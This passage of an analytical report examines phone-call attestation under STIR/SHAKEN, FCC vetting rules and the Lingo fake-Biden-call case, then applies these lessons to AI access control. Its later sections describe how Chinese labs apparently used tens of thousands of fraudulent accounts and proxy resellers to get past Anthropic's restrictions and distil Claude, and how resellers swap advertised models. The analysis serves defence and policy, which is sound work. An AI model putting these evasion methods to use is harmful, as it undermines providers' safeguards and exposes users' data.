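Lingo gave the FCC two different explanations. On February 20 it said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A. On March 27 it said that the A followed from company policy. Under that policy, a customer using another carrier's numbers still got an A if it certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had verified their numbers. Life had done so on a one-page, tick-box form in July 2021. Lingo did nothing else to check whether Life's customers were allowed to use the number in the fake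 Biden calls.

Lingo could argue that its agreement with the customer was enough, because the technical standard lists a "business agreement" among the ways to establish that a customer may use a number. The FCC replied that a blanket form gave Lingo no evidence about this number and left all the checking to the customer. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls that its staff had verified. The law allowed up to $24,496 per violation. Shortly before the FCC released its notice, Lingo disclosed a larger total of 13,235 A-graded calls from Life, but the agency had no time to check that figure and did not use it.

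The two sides settled in August 2024 for $1 million, which Lingo agreed to pay in four instalments over a year. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls. For three years it may give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller. It also may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls.

Lingo had researched Life under its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and had 16 years of Life's traffic to look at. But it could not tell from any of this what one of Life's clients would do, and Lingo's grade covered that client too.

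### How often is the top grade wrong?

The clearest evidence comes from invalid numbers, such as those that no carrier has assigned to anyone. No customer can have a right to such a number, so an A is always wrong. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics to carriers, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers put an A on around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers on 57%. TNS (2026) later put the share for 2025 at "up to 13%", without separating large carriers from small ones.

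The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. The A attestations were false, but a B can be correct on a spoofed call because it doesn't confirm the caller's right to use the number.

Tracebacks also turn up doubtful A grades. Only the carrier that originates a call may give it an A, but in 2024 the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) found 336 traces in which a different company had signed the A-graded call. The ITG identified the signer in 70% of its traces, and the mismatches were roughly a tenth of those. Some may have an innocent explanation, because carriers could at that time have another company sign calls under that company's name.

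In 2025 the ITG found about 75 traces in which a spoofed number had an A, according to TransNexus. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the call's path had given an A or a B. If the ITG ran as many traces in 2025 as in 2024, the 75 were about 1.5% of the total. The bankers' much higher figure is consistent with this, because they looked only at calls they already knew to be spoofed, whereas the ITG traces suspicious calls of every kind, including many from numbers that the callers have properly rented.

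The most widely quoted statistic comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), which reports that 89.4% of calls signed by the ten most "prolific robocall signers" had an A. TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, chose these ten by the percentage of their signed calls that were robocalls, so a small carrier can make the list. The 89.4% covers all the calls these carriers signed, including legitimate ones, so it isn't the share of robocalls with an A.

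The figure was 88.1% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, after a brief shift towards Bs in the autumn. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 71%, with most of the rest Cs. The carriers may not have become more honest, though. Of the calls to which these ten signers gave a C, 69% were robocalls, and a carrier isn't supposed to give a C to a call it originates for its own customer.

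Large and small carriers differ even more in the share of calls they sign. TNS (2026) reported that 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers had a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. TNS attributes the gap mainly to older equipment, which can't carry signatures. Of the signed calls between the large carriers, 93% had an A, which is higher than the 89.4% for the ten worst signers. A high share of As therefore doesn't by itself show that a carrier is lying. A carrier that mostly serves its own customers, on numbers it assigned to them, should give mostly As.

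### A test of what the grade is worth

To find out whether a grade is useful, compare bad calls with calls in general:

ratio = share of bad calls with an A ÷ share of all calls with an A

If the ratio is 1, the recipient learns nothing from an A, because bad calls get it as often as other calls do. An A is reassuring if the ratio is below 1 and a warning sign if it is above 1. The recipient can multiply the chance that a call of any grade is bad by the ratio to get the chance that an A-graded call is bad.

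Suppose a carrier receives 1,000 calls, of which 50 are scams and 600 have an A:

| Scams with an A | Share of scams with an A | Share of all calls with an A | Ratio | Chance that an A-graded call is a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 60% | 1 | 5% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% |

In the middle row, the grades don't help the carrier tell scams from other calls, even though 60% of the scams have the top grade.

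In TransNexus's August 2026 data, 1.6% of A-graded calls were robocalls, compared with 3.2% of all calls, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio was 1.2 for B-graded calls and 2.4 for C-graded calls. The grades therefore carry some information about robocalls. They may carry less about fraud, since some robocalls are lawful and some scammers speak to their victims live.

The test fails if the two shares come from different sets of calls. Numeracle told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A. Of the calls that TransNexus's customers received in September, 25.7% had an A. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.9, which would suggest that illegal calls are more likely than calls in general to have an A. But most of the September calls arrived with no grade, because they had never had one or had lost it on the way. Among those that arrived with a grade, 72% had an A. If Numeracle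 counted only graded calls, the ratio is about 0.7, which would suggest that illegal calls are less likely to have an A.

The figures for the ten worst signers answer a different question, which is whether an A helps to distinguish these carriers from the rest:

| TransNexus data | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that arrived with a signature | 38.0% | 54.8% |
| Share of As among all graded calls | 72% | 71% |
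| Share of As among calls signed by the ten worst signers | 89.4% | 71% |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In August the ratio was 1.0, so a call with an A was no more or less likely to have come from one of these ten carriers. A terminating carrier would have learned more from the signer's name.

### The signature still names someone

Defenders of call signing say that a signature is useful even when the grade is wrong, because it identifies a company that is accountable for the call. According to STI-GA (2026), the industry board that governs call signing, this makes tracebacks faster. If the signer originated the call, investigators can go straight to it without asking each carrier in turn. TransNexus reports that the signer was the originator in 65% of traces in 2025.

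The share should rise, because the FCC now requires each carrier to sign with its own certificate. More than 550 carriers joined the signing system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900. But about 45% of calls still arrived without a signature in August 2026. In some traces, the signer didn't appear in the call's path. TransNexus has wondered whether some companies send calls over older lines to strip out their names.

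Terminating carriers can also discount a grade based on who signed the call. If a third of one signer's calls were robocalls, a terminating carrier can treat that signer's next A grade with suspicion. TransNexus recommends this approach and sells software that could support it.

Attaching a company's name to a grade deters false grades only if the company faces consequences for them. The Lingo settlement shows that the FCC can act. By January 31, ten days after the calls, the ITG had identified Lingo, and Lingo had named Life as its customer. The board can revoke a carrier's right to sign, and in 2025 it did so 99 times for unpaid fees, 99 times for missing revenue data and seven times after the FCC had removed a carrier from the Robocall Mitigation Database. In its annual report, STI-GA mentions no revocations for false grades.

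### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC proposed to write the three grades into its own rules and to specify what a carrier must know before using them:

- A carrier could give an A if it assigned the number to the customer itself. It could also accept a delegate certificate, a digital proof from the carrier that did assign the number.
- A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would not be enough. This would rule out Lingo's form.
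- A carrier would have to meet the KYC rule before giving an A or a B. If its customer is another phone company, it would have to meet the know-your-upstream-provider rule instead.
- Carriers could not deliberately grade too high or too low, or make a grade depend on what the customer buys.
- The company that serves the end user directly would have to choose the grade, even if it is only a reseller.

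A grade would be improper if it conflicted with information that the carrier has "or is required to have", so a carrier couldn't defend a false A by saying it had never asked for that information.

The FCC also asked whether it should forbid carriers from blocking or labeling calls that have an A once the standards are stricter. That would reward honest callers, whose calls are sometimes blocked by mistake, but it would also make a false A much more valuable to scammers.

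Some callers rent huge quantities of numbers and discard each after a few calls, or even one. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes New Numbering Policies to Combat Illegal Robocalls* notes that these numbers can get an A. That grade is accurate even if the call is a scam, so perfect grading would not solve this problem.

In a separate March 2026 proposal, the FCC asked whether to let companies resell numbers only once, and whether to hold the originating carrier and the reseller jointly liable for illegal calls. The trade association INCOMPAS (2026) objected that resale limits would disrupt wholesale arrangements that help competition.

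### When a reseller vouches for AI users

A reseller that tells a model provider it checks its users is in much the same position as Life. It earns money from those users, and the provider can't verify the claim without knowing who they are. The provider also earns money from the reseller's traffic, so, like Lingo, it has a reason not to question the reseller closely.

OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers directly for their least restricted cybersecurity services instead of relying on such assurances. For ordinary API access, OpenAI makes its customers responsible for their users' conduct. Like a signature, this rule gives OpenAI someone to hold accountable, but it doesn't provide the users' names.

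A model provider has one advantage over a carrier, because it can compare what a reseller says with what the reseller's users ask for. If a company claims to run a homework app and its users keep requesting malicious code, the provider has reason to doubt the claim. The provider has much less to compare under zero data retention.

### When a vendor vouches for a document

Persona, which checks identity documents for OpenAI and Anthropic, is paid by the companies that rely on its checks, whereas a phone carrier is paid by the customer it vouches for. This makes Persona's word more credible. But a vendor like Persona can only say that a document looks genuine and that the face matches. It can't say what the person will do with the account or whether they are acting for somebody else.

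Image generators have also made the narrow point harder to establish. Wu and colleagues explain that current models can produce readable documents and keep the same face across many pictures. They cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people using such tools to alter images of identity documents. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people did little better than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones. Nobody has a good measure of how often forgers use these tools, and public reports can't provide one.

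Asking for more pictures may not help much, because one person could have forged an ID card, a utility bill and a photograph of an office that all match. Wu and colleagues recommend checking important claims against original records and through a separate channel. A provider can look up a company's registration number in the official register, which a forged image can't change. But the register shows only that the company exists, so the provider must still find out whether the applicant works there. The FCC required Lingo to confirm this for its business customers, for example from a letter of authority or board minutes.

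Model providers could apply the ratio test to their own accounts. Suppose 10% of a provider's accounts have passed an ID check, but only 2% of the accounts it bans for misuse have. The ratio is 0.2, which suggests that verified customers are much less likely to misuse the service. The populations may differ here as well, since Anthropic asks for ID from some accounts it has already flagged, and its verified group may therefore contain an unusually large share of suspects. A low ratio might also mean only that the provider watches its verified customers less closely.

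### Data centres, students and start-ups

The November 2026 export rule requires a chip seller to learn whom a data centre will serve. Much of that information has to come from the data centre, which earns rent from its customers. The data centre, in turn, relies on what those customers say about their owners.

A tick-box form like Lingo's wouldn't protect a data centre that ignored signs of the truth about its customer. Convincing but false ownership papers might protect a data centre, because the rule depends on what the company knew.

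Students, researchers and start-up founders often vouch for themselves, but a student can use a university email address for work unrelated to a course, and a start-up may have a website but no customers. A company that never checks such claims has even less to rely on than Lingo did, because Life at least had a long record.

How much checking makes sense depends on what a customer gains by claiming a status. A provider loses only a little money when someone poses as a student to get a discount, so it can decide for itself whether checks are worth the trouble. But other people bear the loss if someone posing as a researcher gets help with dangerous biology or hacking, so Anthropic has good reason to demand the evidence it does from small security-testing firms.

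### Who pays for a false statement?

| Statement | Who gains if it is false | Who bears most of the loss | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier: "This customer may use this number" | Carrier and caller | The person called | A fine, or losing the right to sign calls |
| Reseller: "I check my users" | Reseller and user | Victims of the misuse | Its account with the provider |
| Verification vendor: "This document is genuine" | The person with the forgery | The provider and any victims | Its contract with the provider |
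| Data centre: "No large customer needs a licence" | Data centre and customer | The public, if the export controls fail | Export penalties and future chip supplies |
| Customer: "I am a student" | Customer | The provider, or victims of misuse | The account |

In most rows, the loss falls largely on someone who had no part in the statement. A penalty can correct this only if it is large enough and likely enough. Lingo's $1 million penalty comes to about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls, far more than a carrier makes from a call. But a carrier that earned one cent from every falsely graded call would still profit if the FCC fined it $250 for fewer than one such call in 25,000.

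AI resellers and self-declared students usually risk only a closed account, which matters little to anyone who can easily open another. The FCC's idea of joint liability would give model providers a stronger reason to check resellers' claims, because a provider would share the cost when a reseller's user caused harm. Providers might also refuse to deal with small resellers, including honest ones, whose claims cost too much to verify.

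## How do phone companies that are cut off return under new names?

The owners of a phone carrier that loses its access can start another company and add it to the Robocall Mitigation Database by filing a form. The FCC then has to build a case against the new company. In 2026 the agency proposed much stricter vetting of both callers and carriers, but it doesn't appear to have adopted either proposal by early December.

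### Companies that reappear

The FCC's May 2026 proposal quotes the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which has found groups of carriers that appear to be "alter egos" of a single business. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, called it "a recurring problem" that punished companies reappear as new ones. The association has its own interest in stopping scammers, because recipients' carriers may mistake its members' many lawful calls for scams.

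A new name helps a blocked company return because the FCC's blocking orders apply to particular companies. The agency first sends a notice about suspected illegal calls, then an initial order if the response is inadequate, and then a final order telling other carriers to stop accepting the company's calls. The company gets time to respond at each stage. If its owners open a successor in the meantime, the FCC may have to repeat all three stages.

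### SK Teleco kept its access for over a year

SK Teleco stayed connected without changing its name, even though it ignored 16 traceback requests. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cuts SK Teleco’s Access to U.S. Voice Networks* (2026) places the company in Missoula, Montana. The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) describes 13 calls from January and February 2025 in which a recorded voice claiming to be "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart announced a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5. People who pressed 1 to cancel, or called back, reported reaching live operators, some of whom posed as federal officials and asked for Social Security numbers.

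| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21 to February 3, 2025 | The 13 Walmart calls |
| March 31 to April 11, 2025 | SK Teleco ignores 16 traceback requests |
| December 2, 2025 | FCC sends its notice |
| December 3 and 10, 2025 | SK Teleco responds but doesn't complete the traces |
| April 20, 2026 | FCC issues its initial order, which SK Teleco never answers |
| June 12, 2026 | FCC removes SK Teleco from the database |

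SK Teleco blamed a spam filter for the missed requests. It also said it had blocked the Walmart traffic on April 12, 2025, so the order doesn't show that those calls continued until the company was removed. But SK Teleco kept its access for 14 months after the last unanswered request.

Other carriers could have acted sooner. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, told the FCC that tracebacks "continuously apprised" the companies further along the call chain of SK Teleco's role in scam calls. It said those companies kept letting the calls through despite the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule.

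Another company, Ananya, appeared in 298 tracebacks between June 2024 and May 2025, despite an official notice in 2024, according to Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown*. That equals about 6% of all the tracebacks the ITG ran in 2024. Many of the calls impersonated well-known brands.

### New companies every month

The Industry Traceback Group (ITG) identified 714 carriers in 2024, of which 275 (39%) were new. In 2025, an average of 30 or more new carriers appeared in tracebacks each month, or at least 360 over the year, according to TransNexus's report on the ITG's presentation to the FCC.

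These figures don't show how many carriers came back under new names. A carrier counts as new when it first appears in a traceback, even if it has been in business for decades. It may also be an honest intermediate carrier that happened to handle a bad call. The number of new carriers could rise simply because the ITG ran more traces or looked into different kinds of scams.

Most of the new carriers in 2025 were in the United States, according to their database filings. Some filings used the stolen identities of real carriers or other companies. The ITG had already reported repeated cases of impostors in 2024, some with web addresses resembling those of real carriers. It found them especially often behind calls that impersonated government agencies, utilities and banks. A carrier whose identity is stolen may have to explain calls it never handled.

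The FCC is also looking into whether people set up dummy filings that others can later use to start sending illegal calls quickly. Its own figures suggest that a filing is weak evidence that a carrier has adopted call signing. In July 2026, 6,689 filings listed the carrier as having fully or partly adopted it, but only 2,143 carriers were on the list of those authorised to sign, according to the FCC's proposal on the database. The FCC asked whether some companies share an authorisation, which could explain part of the gap.

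### Did the calls really move to the United States?

The share of tracebacks that end abroad fell from about 50% in 2020 to under 10% in 2025. The simplest explanation is that stricter rules kept foreign traffic out. Since April 2023, US carriers may accept calls that show a US number directly from a foreign carrier only if that carrier is in the database. Gateway carriers must also vet the foreign companies that send them calls.

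But the same rules gave foreign carriers a reason to look American. In its July proposal, the FCC said it believed some were setting up nominal US offices, perhaps no more than a rented server or a shared address. A carrier that looks domestic avoids the extra scrutiny that other companies give calls from countries known for scams, and its calls may get a different attestation. Because carriers declare their own location, the ITG would count these calls as domestic.

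An intermediate possibility is that a caller abroad buys service directly from a genuine US carrier. The traceback then correctly ends in the United States even though the caller isn't there. The FCC asked in its April proposal how often foreign customers do this.

The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The FCC and the ITG have both warned about front companies, so the fall probably overstates how much foreign traffic has disappeared. The owners' countries of residence, the banks that pay the bills and the network addresses that calls come from might settle the question, but company registrations can't. The National Consumer Law Center argues that carriers can usually see the banks and network addresses already.

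The FCC has proposed to treat a carrier as foreign if its owners formed it outside the United States, even if it has a US office. Under this rule alone, a company formed in Delaware but run from abroad would still count as domestic, so someone would have to check who owns it to find the foreign connection.

*Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly. Such a ban works against companies whose ownership is already known.

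### A few carriers handle most of the bad calls

ZipDX told the FCC in December 2025 that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls ZipDX had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The 25 were about 0.2% of the 10,872 carriers in the database in April 2026. ZipDX's sample may not represent all illegal calls, and a large carrier could be among the 25 just because it handles many calls of every kind.

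Still, the figures suggest that officials don't have to investigate thousands of companies, despite the high turnover. A new carrier needs an established one to accept its calls, so the names at the start of the chain can keep changing while much of the traffic passes through the same companies further along. In 2025 state attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 small carriers and later opened investigations into four of the largest intermediate carriers, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

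How much good it does to cut off a carrier depends on how long it operated beforehand and how soon its owners return. Suppose they repeat the same cycle:

share of time connected = months before cut-off ÷ (months before cut-off + months to return)

SK Teleco lost its access about 17 months after the first of the Walmart calls. If owners took that long to lose each company and one month to replace it, they would be connected 17 months out of every 18, or 94% of the time. The table also shows shorter periods, which are illustrative:

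| Months before cut-off | Return takes 1 month | Return takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 94% | 74% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 14% |

Stricter entry checks do little if each company lasts 17 months, and fast removal is much less effective if a replacement is ready within weeks. The 2026 proposals try to tighten entry checks and speed up removal.

### What the FCC proposed in April and May 2026

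In its April proposal, which concerns callers, the FCC asked whether originating carriers should have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number before providing service. Customers who make very large numbers of calls would also have to say what the calls are for and which network addresses they will come from. Carriers would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026). The FCC also proposed penalizing carriers for each illegal call instead of for each customer they failed to check.

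The FCC rejected a proposal that bears directly on resellers. The Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, wanted to let carriers rely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks that another company had already done, but the FCC thought this would create a loophole.

The May proposal would replace the general KYUP rule with detailed duties, and it asks much more of carriers than the April proposal asks of callers:

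| | Callers (April) | Carriers that send calls (May) |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Physical address, possibly excluding virtual offices and PO boxes | A real place of business, with virtual offices and PO boxes excluded |
| People | Customer's name and ID number | Copies of leaders' IDs, and the name and stake of everyone who owns 10% or more |
| History | Possibly a check against official lists of criminals and terrorists | Business names from the past three years, and investigations from the past five |
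| Business | Intended use, for high-volume customers | Services offered and types of customer |
| Later checks | When warning signs appear | Continued monitoring of calls and legal status |

Several of these duties are aimed at successor companies. A carrier would have to disclose investigations into other companies where its owners or leaders held similar positions, so operating under a new name wouldn't hide an earlier case. It would also have to say whether another carrier had refused or dropped it. The company considering the application would speak to at least one of the applicant's leaders. It would also compare the applicant's details with those of current and former business partners to see whether the applicant might be replacing one that had got into trouble.

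The 10% threshold is stricter than the 25% that Egan and Heim borrowed from the Treasury for cloud customers. It also covers indirect stakes, so an owner couldn't avoid disclosure by holding the shares through another company. But applicants supply the information themselves, and a person who lends their name to someone else may have a genuine ID and a clean record.

Monitoring is meant for applicants who get past the first check. A carrier would have to analyse the calls it receives and look into new evidence about the sender. It would then have to refuse or end service if it had reasonable grounds to think the sender was likely to transmit illegal calls. The FCC suggested a 30-day limit for this, while ZipDX suggested 72 hours for problems that the sender doesn't resolve. The proposal would also remove the words "high volume" from the current rule, so carriers would have to take effective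 measures against any number of illegal calls.

A carrier can compare an applicant only with companies it knows, so the owners of a failed company could apply to a carrier that never dealt with them. The FCC thinks specialist vetting firms could help, since each would see applications to many carriers. It also asked whether to make everyone use one central clearinghouse. The attorneys general suggested publishing the old database filings of removed carriers, which would let anyone compare a new company with the removed ones. Shared records would contain owners' personal details, and carriers might use bad reports to shut out competitors. The FCC asked about both risks.

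### Why vet carriers before callers?

The FCC's reason for demanding more of carriers was that there are far fewer of them than customers. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, against 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, or about 43,000 connections per carrier. One customer may have several connections, so the ratio of customers to carriers is lower than that, but still large. Each carrier also accepts calls directly from only a small number of others, and a phone company is more likely than a shopkeeper to understand why it is being asked for ownership papers.

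The FCC also argued that its other measures often fail when dishonest carriers are on the network. Such a carrier can skip its KYC checks, give false attestations and ignore tracebacks, and it may serve hundreds of callers. Refusing that carrier's calls blocks all of these callers, at least until they find another carrier.

Checks on every caller affect far more people who have done nothing wrong. Two digital-rights groups, CDT and EPIC (2026), and other organisations support the FCC's efforts against robocalls but urged it not to make phone companies collect identity documents from all subscribers.

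But vetting carriers first has limits. It wouldn't have stopped the fake Biden calls if Lingo had passed vetting as an established company, because the problem was how much Lingo knew about its customer's client. Numeracle has also urged the FCC to set strong know-your-customer (KYC) standards. The carriers doing the vetting also earn money from the traffic they are supposed to refuse, so the FCC wants to specify the checks rather than leave them to each company's judgement.

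The KYUP duties would take effect no sooner than 12 months after the FCC publishes a final version, and carriers would then have another six months to review the companies they already serve. Even if the FCC had adopted the rules in December 2026, those reviews might not have been finished until mid-2028.

The July proposal would also tighten the database's requirements. Every carrier would have to name all its related companies and the people who run it, and have an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports four other major sets of proposed robocall rules since late March. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general supported the database changes and asked the FCC to also check each filing before the carrier could send any calls.

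## How do barred AI customers get access through resellers, false accounts and shell companies?

A phone company that loses its access needs a new name and an established carrier willing to take its calls. A barred AI customer may need just a reseller to pass on its requests, because the provider then sees only the reseller's accounts and may not know that the customer exists.

The best evidence is about Chinese AI labs that used Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. These labs have far more money and engineers than most fraudsters, so they aren't typical of people who misuse AI. But their campaigns show how much traffic can get past a provider that asks most customers for little proof of identity.

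### Three labs and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. Anthropic said the labs wanted Claude's replies for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objected that these labs had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions, and that models copied this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards.

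| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the accounts to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
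| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The labs bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. It mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

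Across the three campaigns, each account averaged about 670 exchanges:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670

A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks. Some accounts may have done far more, but judging by the average, a provider could probably check many of these accounts one by one and see nothing odd.

### How Anthropic identified the labs

Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and then who controlled them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. Such evidence can link accounts without identifying who controls them, so Anthropic also needed other clues, such as metadata (the information that accompanies a request).

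Anthropic didn't mention identity documents among its evidence. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it didn't publish the metadata.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch the campaign from data collection to product launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began or how long the accounts stayed open after it noticed them, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic detected the campaign quickly.

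### Later accusations, and China's reply

Other American companies reported similar campaigns. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against its Gemini models.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. That is almost seven times the number it had attributed to the lab in February. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the traffic, neither the bans nor the publicity seems to have stopped Moonshot for long.

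Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its Kimi model's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive data, including working login credentials linked to a Russian defence agency.

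Anthropic linked the most exchanges, 151 million, to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. It had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter that Reuters reported in June. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the labs that Anthropic named in September. Tian called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation was common across the industry.

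China's Ministry of Commerce has also rejected the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, issued after American officials threatened sanctions, the ministry said that the claims "lack any actual evidence". It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It didn't address the claim most relevant to tracing, that the labs used thousands of false accounts.

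In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) sided with Anthropic in a joint advisory on distillation. They named six firms and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

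### The market in resold access

The agencies describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace. Chinese labs also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request.

Many buyers of resold access have no harmful purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to companies' models through the seller's own accounts, in places where the model's maker doesn't sell it, and without saying where the access comes from. The term excludes authorised resale through cloud companies and services that disclose which provider handles each request. Customers of shadow APIs include researchers who can't afford the official price, can't pay by an accepted method or live in a restricted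 country.

Zhang and colleagues began their search for these services with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects whose published code used language models through an API, and 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 services used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

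The sellers are much harder to identify than their academic customers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. These numbers come from services popular with researchers, who publish their code, and services that sell mainly to criminals may be quite different.

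A reseller can also read and keep the prompts and responses that pass through it. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the labs' campaigns used harvested user exchanges as well as proxy networks and fake accounts. An honest customer who buys cheap access from a reseller may therefore be supplying a lab with training data.

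### Do resellers supply the model they advertise?

A reseller can save money by charging for an expensive model and using a cheaper one. Two groups of researchers tested endpoints for this in 2026. An endpoint is one advertised model at one service.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular shadow APIs, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and identifies which known model the answers most resemble. At eleven endpoints (45.83%), the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but differed from it much more than the official service did.

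Some failures look like fraud. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, and a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply one. Those four may be due to LLMmap errors or some other arrangement behind the service.

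Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, used a different test. They asked the official model for obscure facts, mostly numbers, and kept the questions it reliably answered the same way. They kept consistent wrong answers too, because a mistake that one model always makes helps distinguish it from others. They then asked the reseller's model the same questions and counted how often its answers differed. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its own earlier answers 4.3% of the time. One reseller's version also differed 4.3% of the time, but another's differed 47.9%.

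Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven were inconsistent with the official model. Six of these were supposed to be Claude models, which were the most expensive in the test. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and the cheaper version failed on five of them, while the more expensive version failed on one.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints tested | 24, at three services | 28, at six platforms |
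| Endpoints that failed | 11 (45.83%) | 7 (25%) |
| False alarms in the researchers' own trials | 3% | 0 of 16 |

The 45.83% figure is uncertain because LLMmap can flag genuine endpoints by mistake. When Fang and colleagues tried it on 16 endpoints they knew to be genuine, it flagged five, or 31%. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 genuine endpoints, so false positives could account for much of the 45.83%. At the 3% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, it would flag fewer than one. Fang and colleagues were comparing LLMmap with their own method, so they had an interest in finding its faults, and their settings may not have suited it. Their own field result isn't exact either, because two of the seven failures were close to the cut-off.

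An endpoint can also pass an identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three shadow APIs, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 37% through those APIs, compared with about 84% through Google's own. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. The audits are good evidence that some resellers don't deliver what they advertise, but neither reliably measures how common this is across the whole market.

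### What a reseller does to a trace

The model that people think they are using may not be the one that answers them, so its name is an unreliable guide to which provider has the evidence. For example, if police learn that a scammer paid a reseller for Claude, they may ask Anthropic for the records. Anthropic will have none if the reseller sent the scammer's requests to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on its own server. The opposite happened in the Moonshot case, where people who thought they were using Kimi left their prompts in Anthropic's logs.

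The reseller knows where it sent each request and which customer paid. But unlike a phone carrier that must answer a traceback, an anonymous reseller may keep no records, and investigators may not know whom to ask. If the reseller closes, as four of the 17 services did, any records it kept may disappear.

A provider can partly get around this by buying access from a reseller itself. If Anthropic did this and sent distinctive test prompts, it could search its own logs for them and find the accounts the reseller was using. It could then close those accounts, but it still wouldn't know who the reseller's other customers were.

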